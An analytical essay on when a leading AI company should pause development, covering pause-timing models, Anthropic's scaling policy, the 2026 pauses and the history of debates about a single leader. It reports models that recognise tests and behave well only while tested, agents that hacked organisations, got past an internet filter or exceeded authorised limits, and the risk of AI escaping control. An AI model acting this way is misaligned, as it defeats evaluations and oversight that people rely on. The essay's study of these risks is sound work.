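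- Safety research is going slowly because the AI isn't capable enough. They expect the opposite problem, with people unable to check the AI's work fast enough.
- The company has a method that it trusts to prevent scheming in stronger models, but it still has other work to do before the handoff.
- The company wants to use AI for something other than a handoff, such as enhancing human intelligence.
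- The company's leaders refuse to stop, so its safety team can only wait for more capable AI to help with the work.

The right point to pause may be hard to recognise. If AI is much better at capability research than at the conceptual parts of safety research, it might already be speeding up capability research enormously by the time it could take over the safety work.

Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to follow this plan. They think companies will go past the pause point too quickly and then put off a deliberate handoff for too long, because they want to keep people involved. AI systems would then end up in charge because people could no longer keep up, and no one would have checked that the systems were ready.

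### An early pause or a late one

Gan calculates the best time for a leader to start a pause when its rival doesn't stop. The best time is the start of a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed, and month 14.8 of one that would last 36 months.

Much of the difference comes from the growth of computing power, which lets a leader advance twice as fast after a 12-month pause. In the slower takeoff, a pause at the start therefore delays the finish by only two months, and the leader loses much of the safety learning it would have done on the way. Delaying the pause is also fairly safe in that case, because AI improves little in the first year.

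The table applies Gan's equations to a 12-month pause in which the leader moves its capability research chips to safety research. It includes only the risk from the leader's own AI, which is 75% without a pause.

| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the capability scale covered by month 14.8 | 48% | 8% |
| Delay to the finish if the pause starts at month 0 | 5.2 months | 2.0 months |
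| Delay to the finish if it starts at month 14.8 | 10.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Catastrophe probability if it starts at month 0 | 20% | 28% |
| Catastrophe probability if it starts at month 14.8 | 47% | 25% |

Choosing the wrong one of these two dates loses only 3 percentage points in the slower takeoff, but 27 in the faster one. A leader that doesn't know how fast the takeoff will be should therefore lean towards pausing early, at least in this model.

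Unlike the roadmap, Gan assumes that a month of safety research is worth the same at any stage. By his equations, a pause that begins in month 12 of the 18-month takeoff would be as good as one at the start if research during the later pause were nearly twice as productive. AI that can do most safety research might easily make it that productive, unless people have to check nearly everything the AI does. But the leader would first have to get through 12 months with about a 15% chance of catastrophe.

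A leader with a rival has another reason not to leave all the delay until late. In Gan's model, a limit on monthly risk raises the risk for the world because it slows the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when AI is already very capable and the rival can catch up. Requiring labs to reserve computing power for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly.

### What tests can miss

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026 it warned that its current tasks can't give reliable results above 16 hours, so it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level. If this measure doubled every four months, AI could go from 16-hour tasks to 160-hour ones in just over a year. The test wouldn't show the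 change clearly, and a leader could cross the roadmap's pause point during that time.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its policy for handling catastrophic risks, says that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and may eventually do much of the research used to judge whether AI is safe. The evidence would then be least trustworthy at about the time a company most needs it for a handoff.

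Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model is dangerous. A test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 3%. But if dangerous models recognise the test half the time and then behave well, the test catches only 45% of them, and the chance after a pass is about 13%. A leader that should stop when the chance is 10% or higher should then stop even if its model passes.

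Even with honest results, a leader may not be able to tell when to spend its lead. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models gave novices little help with chemical and biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, calls this the "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and expects companies to spend a long time unable to show either that their AI is safe or that it is dangerous.

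A leader that stops at the start of the grey zone may not persuade anyone else to stop, but if it waits for proof of danger, it may stop too late.

### When Anthropic would delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) put the burden of proof on those claiming a model was safe. It described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

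In the appendix on competitors in Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations.

| What Anthropic has to believe | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
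| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay as needed until its own measures reduce risk at least as much as theirs |

If a competitor merely has a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

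Neither promise to delay applies if a careless rival is close behind, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures. The pressure to cut corners is greatest in this situation.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, automated research is plausibly a major cause, and the faster pace looks likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic admits this threshold has been hard to define. In July it clarified that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

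In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR thought help from AI explained much of the speedup. The estimate sounds close to the threshold but can't alone show that Anthropic has crossed it, because Anthropic's definition covers capabilities in general and uses a different baseline.

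Even if it has, the promise for a leader probably wouldn't apply. WPXI also reports that Amodei thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### The case for a weaker promise

Karnofsky argues that a company shouldn't promise to pause alone when it can't say in advance when that would be the right decision. He gives several reasons:

- **Pressure on risk assessment.** If declaring a model dangerous would force the company to stop, staff have a strong reason to find that it isn't. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions because of it.
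- **Goals that nobody can reach in time.** He saw no plausible way to protect Anthropic's models from the best-resourced states within about two years unless the company paused, perhaps for years, or slowed down almost as much.
- **The response of rivals.** In early 2026, he expected some competitors to treat a lone pause as an opportunity to raise money and recruit staff, while governments dismissed it as a false alarm.
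- **Bargaining power.** A company that is winning can more credibly propose that everyone stop than one that has fallen behind.

Karnofsky still thinks pausing alone could be right in some circumstances. He has described them in a document, but it is private, so outsiders can't use it to predict what Anthropic would do or to hold the company to it.

One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. The reader saw the change as a broken promise. Competitors and governments could therefore have less reason to rely on any later promise to pause.

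In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who work with the research organisation GovAI, also began with a negative view of the change. They worried that it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause could also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, whereas a report in which it admits to high risk and justifies going ahead would attract less attention.

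They became more positive after studying the details. The old policy already had an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, and they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it is going ahead.

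But the change also means that Anthropic now starts with weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, it started with strong ones and could weaken them if others didn't match them. The policy therefore now favours continuing, rather than caution, when nobody knows who is ahead.

### Who decides that a company leads?

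Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development can continue. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its own AI matters less because of other companies' AI.

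The policy requires outside review of the report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk themselves. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. But they mainly check the company's account of its risks, and the policy doesn't make anyone outside Anthropic responsible for deciding whether the company is ahead.

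Anthropic's leaders can end a delay by concluding that the company no longer has a significant lead, but they have to judge this with poor information. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know how well competitors control their risks or how capable their unreleased models are. According to the appendix, Anthropic will often have to rely on its best judgement.

A leader that underestimates its rival can lose its lead even if it never completely stops capability research. In Gan's main example, the rival never overtakes a leader that keeps at least 0.86% of its computing power on that research. If the leader keeps only 0.5%, the rival overtakes it after about 20 months. If the rival's own research is twice as fast as the leader thinks, the leader needs to keep at least 3.4% to stay ahead.

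Outside evaluators could help judge who is ahead if they worked inside several companies and could compare them without revealing secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that neither has fully kept this promise, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators would need to see the details the companies most want to hide, such as new methods and unfinished models.

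The same essay questions Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. According to the essay, he does not explain how he would discover this. A written list of results that would change his mind, shared with the board or an evaluator in advance, would make the statement easier to test.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. They announced most of these pauses themselves. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several of the incidents that preceded the pauses.

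| What stopped | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August: higher-risk training environments and outside cyber tests | A review of 141,000 test runs found that Claude had hacked three organisations | Several weeks for the training environments |
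| OpenAI, September: other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, September: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits | OpenAI shelved the release planned for October |
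| Anthropic, November: the first stage of training for its next model | No specific incident | At least six weeks, until January |

(The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September training pause to earlier incidents in which its agents probed American government websites.)

Four of the five followed bad behaviour that the company had already seen. These cases are consistent with Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. An incident gives a company something concrete to show its staff, investors and government, which an ambiguous test result may not. But a company that waits for incidents stops only after its safeguards have failed. That may be tolerable when the result is a hacked website, but not if the first serious failure is an AI that escapes permanently.

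Anthropic's November delay is the closest of these cases to a leader choosing to spend part of its lead. WPXI reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" given how close American companies are, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. A short, renewable pause is a sensible response to uncertainty, because Anthropic doesn't have to guess the full length of its lead in advance and can look again at its rivals before deciding to wait longer.

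The company also postponed the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to improve AI capabilities.

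But smaller-scale research continues, so Lifland's team expects such a delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Anthropic may therefore be giving up less than six weeks of its lead, and gaining less than six weeks of extra time before those capabilities arrive.

There is little sign so far that rivals gained much from these pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, soon after its August pause, and by 7 September the model shared first place on Artificial Analysis's index of AI capability. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 5 points ahead of Astra's earlier score. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the agent incident at OpenAI, so it must have done almost all the work before OpenAI's September pause could have helped.

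Investors didn't punish Anthropic either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the November delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. One day's price is too little evidence to tell whether investors would accept a six-month delay, especially if a rival released a better model in the meantime.

These pauses are a weak test of whether a leader can stop alone without losing its lead. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in August, which limited how much either could gain on the other. The pauses with a known length lasted weeks, and much of the companies' other research continued. A rival that needs six months to catch up would have had little chance to do so.

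## How support for a single leader changed from 2008 to 2026

In 2008, the main argument about a single leader was whether one careful team should try to build very powerful AI before anyone else could. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were calling for everyone to slow down together. Several people changed their minds in between, and some explained why. If beliefs about takeoff and alignment difficulty determine who wants a single leader, support should have shifted when those beliefs did. We can check this for only a few prominent people, who aren't a representative sample.

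### 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. They debated again in person in June 2011, and Hanson added another post in 2014, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as farming and industry did, with many people improving one another's inventions over decades (Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a short history). Yudkowsky expected a fast, local jump, in which a single AI would leave everything else far behind within weeks or even hours. He noted that most critics doubted the "fast" part, while Hanson doubted the "local" part. The "local" part matters more to whether a single leader emerges, because nobody would pull ahead if AI made the whole economy grow ten times faster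 but spread the growth evenly.

Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains are only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size, yet people can do vastly more than chimpanzees. He concluded that evolution hadn't run into diminishing returns before it reached human intelligence. An AI could also rewrite its own thinking processes, which no animal has been able to do. Hanson compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got thousands of details right. No theory of cities would let someone suddenly build one vastly better than New York, and he thought the same was true of minds.

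During the debate, Yudkowsky described three ways the technology might turn out:

1. Progress is smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even if developers keep their discoveries secret.
2. One developer can dominate if everyone keeps secrets, but not if they share.
3. Even if everyone shares, one developer eventually makes a further discovery that gives it the option of taking over the world.

He thought AI belonged in the third group. In that case, sharing can't prevent someone from getting the option, so it is very important that a careful project gets it first.

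Hanson (2008) warned in *Total Tech Wars* that expecting a technology to decide a total war could cause that war. If a large enough group expects this, others have to treat the situation as a total war too. He said governments had wasted money on many projects because they overestimated both the benefit of being first and the harm of letting others lead. An AI project that announced a plan to take over the world could provoke a serious conflict even if its AI could never do so.

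But Hanson agreed with much of Yudkowsky's conclusion, given his assumptions. If one AI could suddenly take over, and nobody could stop others from trying to build it, Hanson accepted that the only reasonable strategy was to be first with an AI whose goals its makers really understood. He said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. He found it hardest to believe that an AI could double its abilities in something like an hour, before rival teams had time to react. So their disagreement about a leader came largely from their disagreement about takeoff, as the pattern predicts.

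### 2014: Bostrom's single dominant power

Yudkowsky took the term "singleton" from Nick Bostrom, who used it to mean a world order with one decision-making body at the top. A dominant AI would count, and so would a world government or a computer system that everyone controlled by majority vote. A company with a six-month lead in AI isn't a singleton, though it might become one in a fast takeoff.

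Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a much wider audience. In Grace's online reading group on the book, participants discussed how much a small project would have to improve to dominate the world. By one estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Christiano pointed out that even a thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. Another participant replied that the team might not need to match the whole economy if it could steal resources or disrupt its rivals.

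*Superintelligence 28*, which summarises Bostrom's chapter on collaboration, gives his "common good principle": people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. He thought collaboration should start early, while nobody knew who would gain most, though it would be hard to interest people in a project that didn't yet seem important. He also noted that little collaboration before the transition might lead to a singleton, and so a great deal of coordination, afterwards. Someone can therefore expect a singleton without supporting a race to become one.

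In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed a model much closer to the existing industry. One or more companies would develop AGI within a framework set by government, and people around the world would own shares in them. Bostrom called this "basically the status quo" and said he didn't have a very high level of conviction in it. He wanted people to be able to compare it with proposals for a Manhattan Project or a new international organisation.

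The change seems to have come more from politics than from new evidence about takeoff. *open global investment comparisons and critique* explains that Bostrom meant the plan as a feasible, temporary arrangement while people worked out something better for superintelligence itself, so a person could support it and still expect a singleton later.

### 2018: OpenAI's promise and the turn to gradual takeoff

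In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety. It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but suggested that the promise might be triggered if the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

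This support for a single leader was unusual because OpenAI offered to make someone else the leader. Merging the front-runner with one of its rivals would remove some of the pressure to hurry and give the safety work more staff. The Charter didn't mention takeoff speed, and its promise makes sense whether takeoff is fast or slow, as long as racing is dangerous and the other project is trustworthy.

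However, OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival met its conditions. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and accepted a billion dollars from Microsoft, so helping a competitor could now cost its investors a great deal. The promise also works best if one project is clearly ahead. If several companies are within a few months of each other, they may all reach the two-year mark at about the same time, and the Charter had no rule for who should then help whom.

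Christiano's February 2018 case for a gradual takeoff persuaded many people that rivals would have AI nearly as good as the leader's. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum had believed for years in a fast takeoff and "therefore a unipolar world". That belief gave the writer clear priorities: make the top labs care about safety, solve alignment as rigorously as possible because there would be only one chance, and avoid alarming governments into nationalising the labs. Once at least half-persuaded that takeoff would be slow, the writer worried much more about companies cutting corners to compete, but had much less idea what to do about it.

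People who expected a gradual takeoff therefore had less reason to back a single project, but no obvious alternative. Byrnes replied that alignment research was a top priority either way, since even a ten-year takeoff might be too short to solve the problem and get everyone to accept the solution.

The two sides may have disagreed less than they thought. Issawiki quotes Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, who argued that a fast takeoff would probably begin in a world that less advanced AI had already changed enormously. Governments or companies could possibly use that earlier AI to gain a decisive advantage. On this view, a leader could emerge during the gradual period or in the sudden jump at the end.

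The success of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, didn't settle the argument. Supporters of gradual takeoff could point to a series of models that each improved on the last. In 2021, Yudkowsky admitted that deep learning had advanced and become more general much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. But he didn't move towards Hanson's view, because he took this as a warning that reality could be more extreme than his arguments required.

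### MIRI gives up on being first

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, originally hoped that careful researchers could work out how to build an aligned AI before anyone built a dangerous one. By the end of 2020, it had concluded that its main research programme, begun in 2017, wasn't making enough progress. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* still argued in 2022 that a leading project would have to stop everyone else. In March 2023, he wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down the training of large AI models worldwide.

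In January 2024, MIRI officially made policy and public communication its first priority. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Scher and colleagues at MIRI later drafted a treaty that would stop every developer, including any that MIRI might once have hoped would win.

This is the clearest case of someone's view of alignment difficulty changing the policy they supported. Yudkowsky still thought AI could advance extremely fast, but he no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time. Fast takeoff had been a reason for careful people to race when he thought they might succeed, and it became a reason to halt once he expected them to fail.

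Politics probably contributed to MIRI's shift too. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, few governments would have considered a treaty on superintelligence, so a group that wanted one had little reason to make it its main project. Bourgon attributes the shift mainly to the failure of research, but the public's new interest in AI gave MIRI something else to try.

### From an American lead to a deal with China

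In 2024, Aschenbrenner also expected a fast takeoff, but he thought researchers could probably solve alignment if they had some months to spare. He therefore wanted the United States to build and protect a lead, and expected the government to take charge of the final stage. MIRI also expected AI to improve extremely quickly but didn't think a lead would provide enough time, which again suggests that alignment difficulty matters more than takeoff speed.

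In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The commission cited competition with China, and its case didn't depend on using an American lead to pause for safety. Support for an American leader can therefore grow even if nobody becomes more confident about alignment.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* forecast an American race, while its later *AI 2040* recommends a deal with China. This seems to be a move in the opposite direction, though the difference between a forecast and a recommendation doesn't by itself show that the project changed its mind.

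Kokotajlo's stated changes are smaller and have different causes. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, he said his median date for the automation of AI research was 2027 when he started work on *AI 2027*, rose as high as 2030 in late 2025, and then fell back to about 2028. The interviewer added that, after the Hugging Face attack, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate of the chance of racing ahead by default from 30% to 20%. These estimates are judgements about what governments will do, so they can change even if his view of alignment stays the same.

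Politics also influenced how Kokotajlo presented the plan. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, criticised the scenario for reinforcing the idea of a race with China, which nobody would really win if they lost control of the AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his team talks about a race because policymakers in Washington already do, and conceded that Ngo might be right. The scenario's emphasis on China is therefore weak evidence that his team wants America to win.

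### The calls of September 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow down, citing the Hugging Face attack and faster AI progress since the summer. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models, ETV Bharat reported.

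Amodei gave two new reasons, both about evidence. But commercial position could have pushed these executives in similar directions. A company near the front loses less if everyone slows down than if it pauses alone, and it may keep its position, while a company that is behind loses time it could have used to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest-scoring models that month, which could explain why their leaders were keener on a slowdown than Zuckerberg. Musk fits this explanation less well because his company wasn't clearly in front either, though his three-word post committed him to very little.

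Their later actions are better evidence of their motives. Anthropic gave something up when it delayed its own training in November, though not much. Amodei had moved towards a joint slowdown among companies, but he still wanted democracies to have a lead and continued to argue that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### Do these beliefs predict who wants a leader?

The table compares five cases in which people have given both their expectations and a policy.

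| Who and when | Expected takeoff | Could developers solve alignment in time? | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2008 | Gradual and widely spread | He doubted that the problem would take the form Yudkowsky described | Peaceful competition |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Fast and local | Perhaps, if a very careful project did the work | That project should be first |
| Yudkowsky, from 2023 | Fast | Almost certainly not | A worldwide halt |
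| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Fast | Probably, with some months to spare | An American lead |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Fast | Probably not, without about a decade | A deal between America and China |

Takeoff speed alone is a poor predictor of support for a single leader. Four of the five cases involve a fast takeoff, but only two of those led to support. Taking alignment difficulty into account separates those two from the others, because only in those two did someone think a leader could finish the alignment work in the time it had. This fits the argument that a lead matters most when alignment is hard but solvable. However, five cases can't establish a rule, especially when two of them come from the same person.

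Even if alignment were easy, Kokotajlo would still have reasons to oppose a single leader. He told Lawfare that concentration of power is his second-biggest concern, after loss of control and ahead of a world war. Several competing companies in one country wouldn't reassure him, because its government could nationalise them and leave one person in charge of all the most powerful AI. He therefore proposes publishing AI research so that companies in other countries could catch up. He expects a fast takeoff by default, which makes him more worried about a single leader.

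This can be consistent, as the earlier comparison between the risks of losing control and tyranny shows. Kokotajlo thinks losing control is more likely than not under current conditions. If the chance in a close race is 60% and a few months of lead would remove only a twentieth of that risk, a single leader lowers it by 3 percentage points. Someone who thinks the leader would add more than 3 percentage points to the chance of tyranny should then oppose having one. If the lead removed half the risk, that threshold would be 30 percentage points.

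Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner draw different lessons from the same history. Aschenbrenner admires how the United States used its lead to impose rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo agreed that the leading power had restrained itself to get a deal. But he argued that nuclear weapons were very unlikely to turn on their owners, and that a president couldn't easily use them to become a dictator at home. Both could happen with AI, so he thinks Americans have more reason to want a deal now than they did then. Even with a deal, he gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A.

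Other people want some kind of central authority even if takeoff is gradual. In *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), Yudkowsky hoped that if no AI could improve fast enough to take over, human minds running on computers would set up a shared system of rules, controlled by something like a majority vote. This system would be a singleton, but it wouldn't require one developer to win a race. Without it, he feared that people's descendants would waste the universe's resources fighting each other, and that nobody could stop a sadist with enough computing power from torturing huge numbers of captive minds.

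Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, is a closer exception. He expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, but rejected the idea that it would transform the world almost instantly, because experiments and institutions take time. He still wanted a coalition of democracies to get clearly ahead in AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from their adversaries. He was concerned about who would hold power, and a leader can matter for that reason however long the takeoff lasts.

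Three comments on *Singletons Rule OK* show how much these preferences depend on trust. None of their arguments depends on takeoff speed. One reader feared absolute power so much that he preferred rival powers, even with many deaths, to any singleton he could imagine. Another replied that power corrupts humans but needn't corrupt a well-designed AI. A third thought people unsure about morality should favour a singleton because it could later dissolve itself, whereas nobody could call back competing groups once they had spread through space.

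But one commenter argued directly from alignment difficulty: if nobody can build a friendly AI, a harsh future of endless competition is still better than letting one AI turn everyone into paperclips. Someone who hopes for a good singleton can therefore come to strongly oppose having any singleton after losing confidence in alignment, even if their values haven't changed.
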